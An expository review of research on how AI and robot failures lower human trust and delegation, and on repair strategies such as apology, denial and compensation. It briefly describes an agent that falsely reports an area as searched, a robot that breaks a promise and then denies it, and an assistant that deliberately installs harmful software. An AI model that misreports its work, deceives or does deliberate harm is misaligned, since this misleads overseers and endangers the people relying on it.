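People who trust automation more in general also expect more of a particular AI assistant. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured 240 US adults' general trust in automation on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants then estimated, before seeing an AI assistant attempt a task, how likely it was to get an answer right. Each extra point of general trust went with an estimate 8.4 points higher out of 100. People who knew more about AI also expected more of the assistant.

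Even among people with the same belief about the assistant's accuracy, those with more general trust in automation delegated somewhat more often.

Claims about a system can also raise or lower expectations. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which a system's stated accuracy affected people's trust independently of its actual accuracy. However, if an operator's high opinion of an agent comes only from a brochure, one early failure would lower it a long way in the Beta model, because the operator has little experience to support it.

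### First impressions

An early failure can make a bad impression only on someone who recognises it. For *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 116 people the same 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name from a simulated image classifier. Some participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about insects. The classifier named 19 photographs correctly and 21 wrongly. Participants saw either all the correct names first or all the wrong ones first, and they rated their trust after every five photographs.

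Entomologists who started with the wrong names trusted the classifier less, on average over the session, than any other group. Those who started with the right names lowered their trust once the errors began, so their ratings changed more. The order made little difference to the novices, who went on trusting a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. In the search, an experienced rescuer might give up on an agent after a bad first hour that a new volunteer thought had gone well.

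The entomologists' ratings don't prove that early errors did more lasting damage than late ones. If errors lower trust more than correct answers raise it, whenever they occur, then 21 errors will undo a good start, but 19 correct answers won't make up for a bad one. Both groups could then have ended the session with equally low trust. Low trust in this classifier was also justified, so among the entomologists who saw the bad start, those who kept their first impression were arguably the least misled by it.

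Tolmeijer and colleagues followed 201 participants for longer, over three sessions in a week. Participants looked for housing on a website that listed 12 homes, only one of which met all the requirements given for each search. They could check the homes themselves or ask an automated adviser, and they earned a 25 pence bonus for each right answer. In each session, the adviser was accurate or inaccurate depending on the participant's group. Participants filled in the Jian trust scale at the end of each session.

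Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions were highly influential and that trust changed slowly. After a bad first session, though, trust recovered and could improve significantly when accurate sessions followed.

Recovery may be harder outside such a study. Each session had only two searches, so a bad first session meant a couple of poor recommendations, which participants could check by clicking on the home. The researchers also paid people extra to come back, whereas a customer who gets two bad recommendations on the first day may never return to see the improvement.

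### Early failures and late ones

Researchers disagree about whether failures damage trust more when they happen early (a primacy effect) or late (a recency effect). According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, Desai and colleagues found that a robot's early unreliability affected trust more than later unreliability did.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found the reverse for serious errors. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, either first, last or at a random point. A separate group had already judged which mistakes were severe. Participants rated their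 trust once, after the last image.

Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. In the military setting, a severe mistake at the end left trust about 0.85 points lower than no mistake. In the social media setting, the gap was 0.55 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the moderators whose AI began badly came to see it more favourably, including one who said it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Participants in the military setting were more likely to stay wary after a severe mistake at the start.

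The evidence that timing itself mattered is weaker than these averages suggest. Across severe and minor mistakes, trust averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Freel and colleagues do not list the most direct comparison, between a severe mistake at the start of the military task and one at the end, among their significant differences. When they left out people who had seen no mistakes, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant.

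Part of the disagreement between studies may come from when researchers measure trust. Suppose an operator's trust in the search agent is 80 out of 100. A failure lowers it by 30 points, and each later success restores two. The agent searches ten areas and fails in one, and the operator rates their trust after each area.

| | Average of the ten ratings | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails in the first area | 59 | 68 |
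| The agent fails in the last area | 77 | 50 |

If an operator reacts to an early failure and a late one in exactly the same way, the early failure looks worse when we average the ratings, and the late one looks worse when we take only the last rating. Freel and colleagues used a single rating at the end, when people who had seen an early mistake had since seen 13 correct answers.

The relevant measure of trust for delegation depends on when the operator has to decide. After an early failure, the operator may give the agent less work all day, while a late failure is fresh in the operator's mind when they plan the next search. Late failures are therefore likely to affect delegation more when the next decision is immediate, particularly if the failure was severe.

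Early failures are likely to have more effect when the operator has little other evidence and knows enough to recognise them. They can also change habits in ways that trust ratings do not reflect. In Manzey and colleagues' space capsule experiment, extra checking after the aid's early mistake continued even as trust recovered, so a trust rating taken at the end would have missed most of the mistake's effect.

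### From one task to the next

Many AI assistants do several kinds of work, so an operator may judge an assistant on one task by its record on another. Biswas and colleagues tested this with a simulated assistant that helped with three tasks. It was right 30 per cent of the time when it judged whether sentences were grammatical, 60 per cent when it planned day trips and 90 per cent when it answered questions about pictures. Each of the 240 participants did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied.

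In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw both the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had answered themselves. At the start of each task and after every trial, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right.

Participants' beliefs about the agent partly carried over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Suppose a bad morning leaves an operator's belief in the agent's ability to find people in photographs 20 points lower than it would have been. If the operator then asks the agent to plan routes for the ground party, these figures suggest that the operator's starting belief in its route planning would be 6 to 8 points lower than otherwise.

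This prediction may overstate how much one task changes expectations of the next. Some people are optimistic about AI throughout, so they finish one task and start another with high expectations. Biswas and colleagues also compared starting beliefs within each participant, which removes these lasting differences between people. In that comparison, an earlier belief 10 points higher predicted a starting belief only 0.4 points higher, which could be due to chance.

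That comparison probably errs in the other direction. Someone who happened to start the second task with unusually high hopes would tend to finish it with high hopes too. If they then started the third task with their usual hopes, it would look as if high hopes had led to lower ones.

The varied order of the tasks offers a better test, because participants' optimism did not determine which task they had just done. For every 10 points of accuracy the assistant had in the previous task, participants' starting beliefs in the next were about 0.9 points higher. People who came from the picture questions, where the assistant was right 90 per cent of the time, would therefore start about 5 points higher than those who came from the grammar task, where it was right 30 per cent of the time. Experience with one task seems to affect expectations of another, but the effect was fairly small even for a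 very large difference in performance.

### Slow learning within a task

Once a task was under way, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. To work out the correct change for each person, Biswas and colleagues asked at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 70 and says they would move to 73 after a right answer or 63 after a wrong one is treating their starting belief as if it rested on nine earlier answers. If the assistant's first answer is then wrong, their belief should fall by 7 points under Bayes' rule, but at half that rate it falls by 3.5.

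The exact rate is uncertain because the estimate depends on how well people predict their own reactions. Only about half of the changes in belief came from participants whose predictions passed the strictest checks. Errors in the remaining predictions would make people seem to learn more slowly than they did, although looser checks gave much the same result.

Slow learning makes carry-over last longer. Suppose the bad morning lowers the operator's starting belief for the route-planning task by 7 points, and that belief again counts as much as nine earlier results. After ten routes, the belief would still be about 3 points lower than it would have been without the bad morning if the operator learned at the full Bayesian rate, and about 5 points lower at half that rate.

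Half-rate learning can be consistent with the sharp drops in trust that other experiments found after a single failure. Biswas and colleagues asked participants to forecast the next answer, and people can feel badly let down without changing such a forecast much. After the first few trials of grammar or travel planning, participants also expected mistakes, and they learned the right answer immediately each time.

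### From beliefs to delegation

Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy and their confidence in themselves predicted whether they then delegated. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of delegating an answer, Biswas and colleagues' statistical model predicts a chance of about 55 per cent if their belief in the assistant's accuracy is 10 points higher, and about 46 per cent if their self-confidence is 10 points higher.

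By the same calculation, an operator who starts a task 6 to 8 points lower after the bad morning would delegate 46 or 47 per cent of the time instead of 50. That is a small effect for one operator and one task, but an organisation with many operators might notice it.

The effect could be larger in practice. Participants saw the assistant's answer whether or not they delegated, so even those who distrusted it found out when it was right. An operator who searches a slope alone doesn't see what the agent would have found there, so a low initial opinion of the agent can keep the operator from getting the evidence that would correct it.

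### When carry-over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat completely resetting beliefs about the assistant between tasks as the rational standard. This is right only if the assistant's performance on one task doesn't help predict its performance on the next. If agents that are good at one task tend to be good at another, it makes sense to carry over some of the earlier belief.

How much depends on the correlation between the two tasks. If accuracy varies equally widely across agents on both tasks, then

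Expected change in the next task = correlation × change in the last task

With a correlation of 0.35, an operator who has good reason to think the agent is 20 points worse than average at one task should expect it to be 7 points worse than average at the next. The participants seemed to carry over about that much. If the correlation is zero, the operator should expect the agent to be average at the next task.

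In the experiment, the expectations participants carried over from one task to the next were misleading, because each accuracy level occurred only once. An assistant that had just been right 90 per cent of the time would next be right 30 or 60 per cent of the time, or 45 per cent on average. After the 30 per cent task, the average for the next was 75 per cent. Participants could hardly have known this, so their expectations may still have been sensible.

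The cause of a failure also matters. If the search agent missed a jacket because of glare on the camera, its route planning may still be good. If it reported a gully as searched when no drone had gone there, the operator has reason to doubt its reports on every task, including the routes it says it has checked. A false report could therefore reasonably reduce trust across more tasks than a miss would. Biswas and colleagues' assistant only gave right or wrong answers, so their results can't show whether people make this distinction.

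A loss of trust in one task sometimes doesn't seem to carry over to another. The OpenClaw students trusted the agent less after it sent the unreviewed email, but this did not last into the internship task, where the agent had nothing to send and so could not repeat the mistake.

### From one system to others

An operator who gives up on one search agent may also be reluctant to try its replacement. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. The proposed explanation is that one bad experience weakens a person's belief that people and AI can work well together at all.

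News of a failure can have a similar effect on people who never used the system. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about government services. In one, participants read about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

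Longoni and colleagues ran another study in case readers had thought algorithms worse at this work from the start. They told 502 people that between 35 and 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong on average. After reading about a failure in Michigan, participants still rated an algorithm in Arkansas more likely to fail than a person there (5.44 versus 4.77). They also thought algorithms were more alike than people were, which largely accounted for the difference. How much participants knew about algorithms did not affect this difference.

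In a further study, the difference disappeared when participants read that the algorithms or people doing this work were likely to have little in common. An organisation that replaces a failed agent might therefore benefit from explaining how the new one differs. However, participants in these studies only judged how likely someone else's algorithm was to fail and had never worked with one themselves. People who only imagine a failure tend to react more strongly than those who have experienced one.

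Wrongdoing by one AI also affects how people judge the morality of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an assistant at work that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with about 720 people, the assistant was a chatbot or a human, and participants then judged chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged AIs and humans in general. The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely each group was to behave immorally, after they had read about an assistant of the same kind.

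| Group judged | After normal behaviour | After deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad assistant, whether human or chatbot, made people think worse of other assistants of the same kind, and the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. But the bad chatbot also lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while the bad human hardly changed their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than they see humans.

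The double standard concerns how much opinions changed, not how bad they were. Even after reading about the harmful AI, people thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. One possible explanation is that everyone has met dishonest people, so one more gives them little reason to change their mind, while most have far less experience of AI. If so, the effect should shrink as people get to know a wider range of AI systems. Manoli and colleagues did not measure trust or delegation, and someone who thinks AIs are less moral might still let one plan a trip.

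It can be reasonable to judge one agent by another, because products from different companies may run on the same language model and share its weaknesses. An operator who leaves one product because it invents search reports may find that its rival does the same. But an agent can also keep its name after its maker has replaced the model, and its old failures are then weaker evidence about it than the operator might think. Operators would be better able to judge how far their impression of one system applies to another if they knew which parts the systems shared.

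### From one person to another

An operator can also pick up distrust from a colleague. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies of people who worked with both a human and an AI teammate. The human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust, in both their opinion of the AI and their behaviour towards it.

Colleagues' opinions of an AI were linked, but the link disappeared when people considered their human teammate less trustworthy. This suggests that people used the teammate's opinion as evidence and gave it less weight when they doubted the teammate. If colleagues agreed only because they had watched the AI do the same work, their opinions of each other should not have mattered.

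Distrust picked up from a colleague is useful when the colleague knows something the operator doesn't. If a rescuer warns the next shift that the agent misses people in bright sunlight, the new operator doesn't have to learn this when the agent misses a hiker. But if the rescuer says only that the agent is useless, the new operator may not use it at all. The operator may also hear from three people about the same jacket the agent missed and count it as three failures.

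There is some evidence of this influence outside experiments. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* examined what happened when a large ridesharing platform began recommending where drivers should go. Many drivers avoided following the recommendations. The study identifies two important reasons, drivers' own experience in similar situations and herding (doing what others do).

Herding can lead operators to copy a refusal to delegate without distrusting the agent themselves. A driver who sees others ignore a recommendation may follow them because they seem to know something, or because being wrong feels safer when others are wrong too. A new operator on a team that never lets the agent search alone may likewise refuse to let it do so from the first day, without having any opinion of the agent.

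## How lower trust becomes less delegation, and whether delegation returns

After the search agent misses the red jacket, the operator has to decide who will search the next slope. If the only alternative is to search it personally, the operator has to compare the agent's ability with their own. The operator will use the agent only while they trust it more than themselves, according to a rule Lee and Moray proposed in 1994.

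### Trust against self-confidence

The rule came from experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee had people rate their trust in the plant's automatic controllers and their confidence in running it by hand. A model that combined the two ratings with a fixed bias for each person accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. With the bias, the model could predict different levels of use for two people who gave the same ratings. Each person's bias matched their general attitude towards automation.

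These figures are far higher than the 2 per cent of variation that trust ratings explained in Patton's review. But the review compared different people, whereas Lee's model followed the same people from trial to trial. Models of this type also use earlier values to predict later ones, so some of the close fit may come from people leaving the controllers as they were.

Patton then ran three experiments on the rule. In the first, set in a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the work harder did not change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either, so the rule would not predict a change. In the second, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest level and the hardest. In the third, use depended on how heavy the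 workload felt and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

There is evidence that trust and self-confidence don't change separately, which makes the rule harder to apply. Hoff and Bashir list self-confidence among the influences on situational trust. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), professionals who trusted an AI agent more also felt more confident in the task. But they were working with the agent, so some of that confidence may have been in its help rather than in themselves.

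A link between trust and self-confidence could hide or increase a failure's effect on delegation. Suppose an operator's trust in the agent is 80 out of 100 and their self-confidence is 65. The agent misses a jacket in an image, and trust falls to 70. If the operator looked at the same image and missed the jacket too, their self-confidence might fall to 55, and they would still prefer the agent. If they spotted it at once, their self-confidence might rise to 75, and they would take over the next slope, even though trust fell by the same amount.

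Delegation may also affect trust. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that depending on automation makes people trust it more, because they want to trust what they depend on. An operator with no time to search alone might therefore convince themselves that the agent is more trustworthy. If so, a correlation between trust and use would not show which caused the other.

### When a loss of trust changes the decision

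Comparing trust with self-confidence leaves out what delegation saves and what an error costs. We can add both. An operator who wants the lowest expected cost should delegate when

*S* > *C* × (*a* − *o*)

where *S* is the effort that delegation saves, *C* is the cost of an error, *a* is the agent's error rate as the operator sees it, and *o* is the operator's own error rate. If delegation saves nothing, this becomes a version of Lee and Moray's rule, and the operator delegates only if the agent seems less likely to make a mistake.

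Suppose, using invented figures, that delegating an area saves 3 units of effort, an error does harm equal to 20 units, and the operator errs in 10 per cent of areas. If the operator believes the agent errs in 15 per cent, they expect its extra errors to do 1 unit of harm per area, so delegation is worthwhile. It is still worthwhile at 20 per cent, where the extra harm is 2 units, but not at 30 per cent, where it is 4. The operator's trust can therefore fall a good deal without any change in delegation, until the believed error rate passes 25 per cent.

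Now suppose the operator can also check the agent's work. A check takes 1 unit of effort and catches three quarters of the errors in time to prevent any loss. The table shows the expected loss plus the operator's effort for each option in each area.

| Agent's error rate, as the operator sees it | Search alone | Delegate without checking | Delegate and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
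| 15% | 5 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |

At a believed error rate of 30 per cent, checking the agent's work makes delegation worthwhile again. Checks this easy are worth making once the believed error rate passes about 7 per cent, so the operator should start supervising the agent long before they stop using it. Even if they had to search an area again whenever a check found an error, delegation at 30 per cent would come to about 3.6 units, still less than searching alone.

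The same loss of trust can lead to different decisions, depending on how often the operator errs and how much is lost per error. If a tired operator errs in 20 per cent of areas, searching alone has an expected loss of 7 units, so even an unchecked agent with a 30 per cent error rate is the better choice, at 6 units. If instead an error means a loss of 60 units rather than 20, the operator should stop delegating without checks when the agent's error rate is 20 per cent, because the expected loss would be 12 units, compared with 9 for searching alone.

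People don't make such calculations before every decision, but reviews of experiments also suggest that behaviour changes less than attitudes. Patton and Wickens found that as automation became more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their dependence on it. If the same holds when reliability falls, operators' trust in the agent should drop more than their use of it.

A loss of trust can also change the terms of delegation. Wheeler and colleagues argue that delegating means settling who does the work, who leads, who has final authority and how closely the person and the agent collaborate. Many users of AI agents change these terms after a failure, for example by tightening permissions or checking the agent's work more.

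### Silencing an AI teammate

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear record of people withdrawing an agent's authority to act. In a quiz tournament of 24 matches, 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an agent answer on its own and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer it suggested.

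In the part of the game that tested delegation, a moderator read out a question with clues that gradually became easier. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and barred the whole team from the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering such questions for the rest of the game. One team muted an agent immediately after it responded to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat with "Willy Wonka", at 90 per cent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

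We can estimate how accurate an agent must be for a team to benefit from leaving it active. Suppose the human players would answer a question correctly with probability *h* if the agent did not answer. If we ignore the other team and later bonus points, letting the agent answer should earn the team more points on average when the agent's accuracy is above (5 + 10*h*) / 15. The agent has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time for a team with a 40 per cent chance of answering correctly, and more than 80 per cent of the time for a team with a 70 per cent chance. The agents were right in about 71 per cent of their interruptions, so the same agent could help one team and hurt another.

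An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting in Gor and colleagues' analysis. Teams also muted agents up to 30 per cent more on topics where the agents did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer questions on literature and military history. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game than they would have by leaving their agents active. The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily. One team is weak evidence, but we would expect people with too much self-confidence to make this mistake.

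Teams rarely muted an agent at the best moment, judged against an ideal policy that knew every question and answer in advance. Nearly three quarters of their decisions came later than the ideal and just under a fifth came earlier. The early ones were further off, by about ten questions in a round of 20.

Teams that muted an agent late by this standard may still have been right to wait. The standard relies on knowing the agent's answers in advance, so a team that waits for a second wrong answer before muting an agent will always be late by comparison. Waiting also guards against muting a good agent after one unlucky error. That would have been a serious mistake in this game because a muted agent could not regain its place by answering well.

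Human players still saw suggestions from AI teammates they had muted when they answered bonus questions. A team received a three-part bonus question after winning a question. The human players agreed on an answer to each part, then saw suggestions from both AI teammates and made a final choice. This resembles an operator who no longer lets the agent declare areas clear but still looks at the places it marks.

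The players generally handled this advice well. They missed 3.7 per cent of opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.5 per cent of cases. But when one AI suggestion agreed with the players' own wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 60.7 per cent. An agent's agreement can therefore strengthen misplaced self-confidence and keep people from taking better advice.

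The players were experts at the game and learned almost immediately whether an agent had been right. The question writers had also targeted known weaknesses of AI, and the agents used models from 2024 and 2025. An operator with a stronger agent and slower feedback might mute it less often and notice its failures later.

### Delegation at work and over time

Ma and colleagues studied a task with no quick feedback. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. Everyone used the same coding agent. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for that information.

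Left to itself, the agent usually built the stand-in from the same data it then used to predict that stand-in. The resulting model looked almost perfectly accurate but could not predict who was likely to leave. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw. People who delegated more finished more of the task, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Experts tended to break the problem into steps and check the agent's work, and they finished less of the task.

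In a study of 20 people, Ma and colleagues found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task. Trust was linked to confidence and satisfaction but not to the quality of the work. The researchers present these results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

The novices' difficulties also show a limit to supervision as a response to lost trust. In the illustration above, a check caught three quarters of the agent's errors, but someone who doesn't understand the work might catch one in ten. At a believed error rate of 30 per cent, delegating and checking would then cost 6.4 units, more than delegating without a check. Such a person can rightly distrust the agent and still have no useful way to supervise it. They may also lack the self-confidence to take the task back.

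Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a survey designed to track whether a loss of trust gradually reduces delegation in everyday life, which sessions of an hour or two cannot show. US adults answered it six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. Each time, they rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI system, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions or carry out particular tasks. In the last round, they also reported how many tasks they had given to AI.

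Ehrhardt's analyses follow changes within each person to test whether a change in trust predicts later willingness to delegate, whether losses of trust have more effect than gains, and whether the relationship has thresholds. The abstract does not give the results.

Two features of the survey would make a fall in delegation hard to detect. Participation dropped from 1,007 to 434, and people who had lost interest in AI may have been more likely to drop out. Participants also rated whichever AI was their favourite, so someone who abandoned one system after a bad failure could report high trust in its replacement two months later.

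Companies may also have become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of organisations using agents that let them change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. However, VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups in the two months, and only 140 people responded in August.

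### Apologies, denials and promises

When an operator has taken work back, the agent's makers may try to use what the agent says to persuade the operator to delegate again. Researchers call such attempts trust repair. Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, identify four main strategies in studies of robots: apologies, which express remorse and admit fault; denials, which shift the blame elsewhere; explanations, which give the reason for the failure; and promises to do better.

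The 22 studies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed don't show which way of repairing trust works best. Three found that apologies repaired trust, two found that they did not, and one found that an apology made things worse. One study found that explanations worked and five found that they did not. Denials and promises each had one study in favour and one against. Esterwood and Robert suggest that some of the disagreement comes from differences in how severe the failures were and when the robot responded to them.

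The type of failure may matter too. In a 2004 experiment on trust between people, by Kim and colleagues, participants played hiring managers and watched interviews with an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. When the accountant was accused of not knowing the tax code, participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial. When the accountant was accused of filing it falsely on purpose, they trusted the accountant more after a denial. A denial leaves some doubt about whether the accountant was dishonest, which an admission removes.

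Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested the same idea with a small humanoid robot called Echo. Each of 82 people played ten rounds of a shooting game against it. Echo promised before the third round not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship, then used it during the round. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or triumphantly declared that the player was immobilised. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, the player got a power-up and could freeze Echo.

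| Echo's reaction after freezing the player | Players who froze Echo after an apology | Players who froze Echo after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button" | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Triumph | 30.0% | 60.0% |

Retaliation was most common when Echo celebrated and then denied what it had done, with 12 of 20 players (60 per cent) retaliating. The groups were small, but the difference from the group where Echo's action looked like a mistake and it apologised is unlikely to be due to chance.

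After the game, players rated their trust in the robot higher when it had apologised for the apparent mistake than when it had denied it (3.54 out of 7 compared with 2.73). Players who had met the triumphant, denying robot had retaliated most, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower than those of the other groups. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate reaction, while players had time to reflect before the questionnaire.

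The effect on behaviour also wore off. Players got two more power-ups, in the sixth and ninth rounds, and by then whether Echo had seemed clumsy or malicious made no significant difference to how they used them. Players may have forgiven Echo, or they may have stopped retaliating to score more points. Freezing Echo usually earned fewer points than the other power-up, and most players said strategy influenced their choices. Someone who stopped retaliating for points would not necessarily trust Echo more or give it a job to do.

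Players' own promises also mattered. Twenty felt that they had promised not to freeze Echo, and 90 per cent of them never did, even though it had broken its promise to them, compared with 52 per cent of the other players. An operator who has agreed to use an agent for a whole search might likewise keep using it out of commitment, though the players who kept their word also trusted Echo more.

Even where a denial works, it is a poor strategy for an agent that was at fault. Sebo and colleagues cite a finding that people trust someone less after a denial that turns out to be a lie than after an apology. Passing off a deliberate choice as a mistake can also mislead people about what the robot will do next.

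### After the third failure

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested how well trust repair strategies work when an agent keeps failing. In an experiment with 240 people (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023), a robot co-worker failed each of them three times and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

No strategy for repairing trust fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, restoring people's belief in the robot's benevolence but not in its ability or integrity. Denials were the least effective throughout.

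Full restoration is a demanding standard, and it may be the wrong one for trust in a robot's ability. A robot that has failed three times has shown that it is less capable than people first thought, and an apology doesn't change that, so people who returned to their original opinion would be ignoring the evidence. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to trust in a robot's integrity, but a robot that repeatedly promises to improve and then fails gives people some reason to doubt its word, as in Nagy's coin game.

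Esterwood warned that a robot that improves after its mistakes may not get the chance to show it. Robert added that workers might bypass the robot and do worse as a result. Both are plausible predictions about delegation, but Esterwood and Robert's main results are about how trustworthy people thought the robot was.

### Making good the loss

Compensation may be more effective than words. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence in an online game where a robot repeatedly let its human partner down. Compensation worked best, increasing people's trust and their willingness to collaborate with the robot again, and reducing their discomfort.

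One possible reason, based on the threshold illustration, is that an apology can restore delegation only by changing what the operator expects of the agent, whereas compensation also reduces the loss from an error. Suppose the operator still thinks that the agent errs in 30 per cent of areas, but the agent now covers half of any loss. The expected loss from unchecked delegation then falls from 6 units to 3, which is below the 5 units for searching alone. The operator can reasonably delegate again without trusting the agent's skill any more than before.

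Compensation works only for losses that can be made good. A coding agent's makers can refund its fee or restore a deleted file, and a search agent can fly over a skipped gully again, but neither a refund nor a second search would help if the hiker had died in the meantime. An agent that could compensate for every error might also attract more delegation than its skill deserves, particularly if the compensation goes to someone other than the person harmed. The study measured people's stated willingness to collaborate, so it is uncertain how many would have returned to the robot with something at stake.

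### Restored ratings and restored delegation

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured trust and asked people whether they would delegate again. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. In each task, it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students' average trust before they worked with the robot was 65.3 out of 100.

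| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The apology recovered 44 per cent of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task. The study had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, however, trust fell further after the first apology. Several of them said that on a noisy, hurried building site, they would prefer immediate action to an expression of regret.

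After one failure, 90 per cent of the students said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but after two failures only 63 per cent did. Naderi and colleagues report that average trust after two failures and two apologies was only about four points below its starting level. More than a third of the students were no longer willing to delegate, even though a researcher who looked only at the trust scores might have concluded that the apologies had nearly solved the problem.

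Part of the reason may be that the apologies restored the robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. The trust questionnaire measured both warmth (whether the robot was friendly and pleasant) and competence (whether it was reliable and met the needs of the task). After the apology in the fetching task, warmth scores returned to the high 70s, but competence scores rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Averaging the two makes the robot look almost as trustworthy as before, but an operator who needs bricks will care more about competence.

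Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025), in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, found support for this explanation. They had 373 people direct a humanoid robot to build a virtual tower, step by step, through a series of videos. The robot either succeeded or failed, and was either cheerful or grudging. It either moved only the pieces people asked for or also moved others on its own initiative.

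Participants rated their cognitive trust in the robot (its competence and whether it followed instructions) and their affective trust (qualities such as friendliness). Only cognitive trust predicted whether they were willing to delegate a new task. The robot's personality changed how people felt about it but not their willingness to delegate. Cantucci and colleagues did not test apologies, but their result suggests that an apology that mainly makes a robot more likeable may do little to make people delegate to it again.

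The students who refused the brick-fetching robot a third chance may also have been close to the point where delegation stops being worthwhile. In the threshold illustration, raising the believed error rate from 24 to 26 per cent ends unchecked delegation, though it would barely affect a trust score. Some of the students said that two errors in two simple tasks meant the robot was not reliable enough for construction work. Those who would still delegate said that the apology and the admission of fault justified one more try. Both groups were answering a hypothetical question, so neither had to face the consequences of a third failure.

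People's preferences also depended on the task the robot would do next. When asked which task they would rather give it in future, 77 per cent chose fetching over counting. Some said that carrying was hard work for a person, so even imperfect help was valuable, and that the robot could correct a wrong delivery on its next trip. Those who chose counting argued that a wrong count was easier to check and less dangerous than a wrong delivery. The two groups disagreed about the facts, but both weighed the effort saved against the consequences of a mistake.

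Research on trust repair usually treats trust as the end point. *When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026) reviewed 62 studies and divided the process into four stages: the violation, the person's attempt to make sense of it, the violator's reaction, and the adjusted level of trust. Delegating another task is a further step, and it may not require trust to return to its earlier level.

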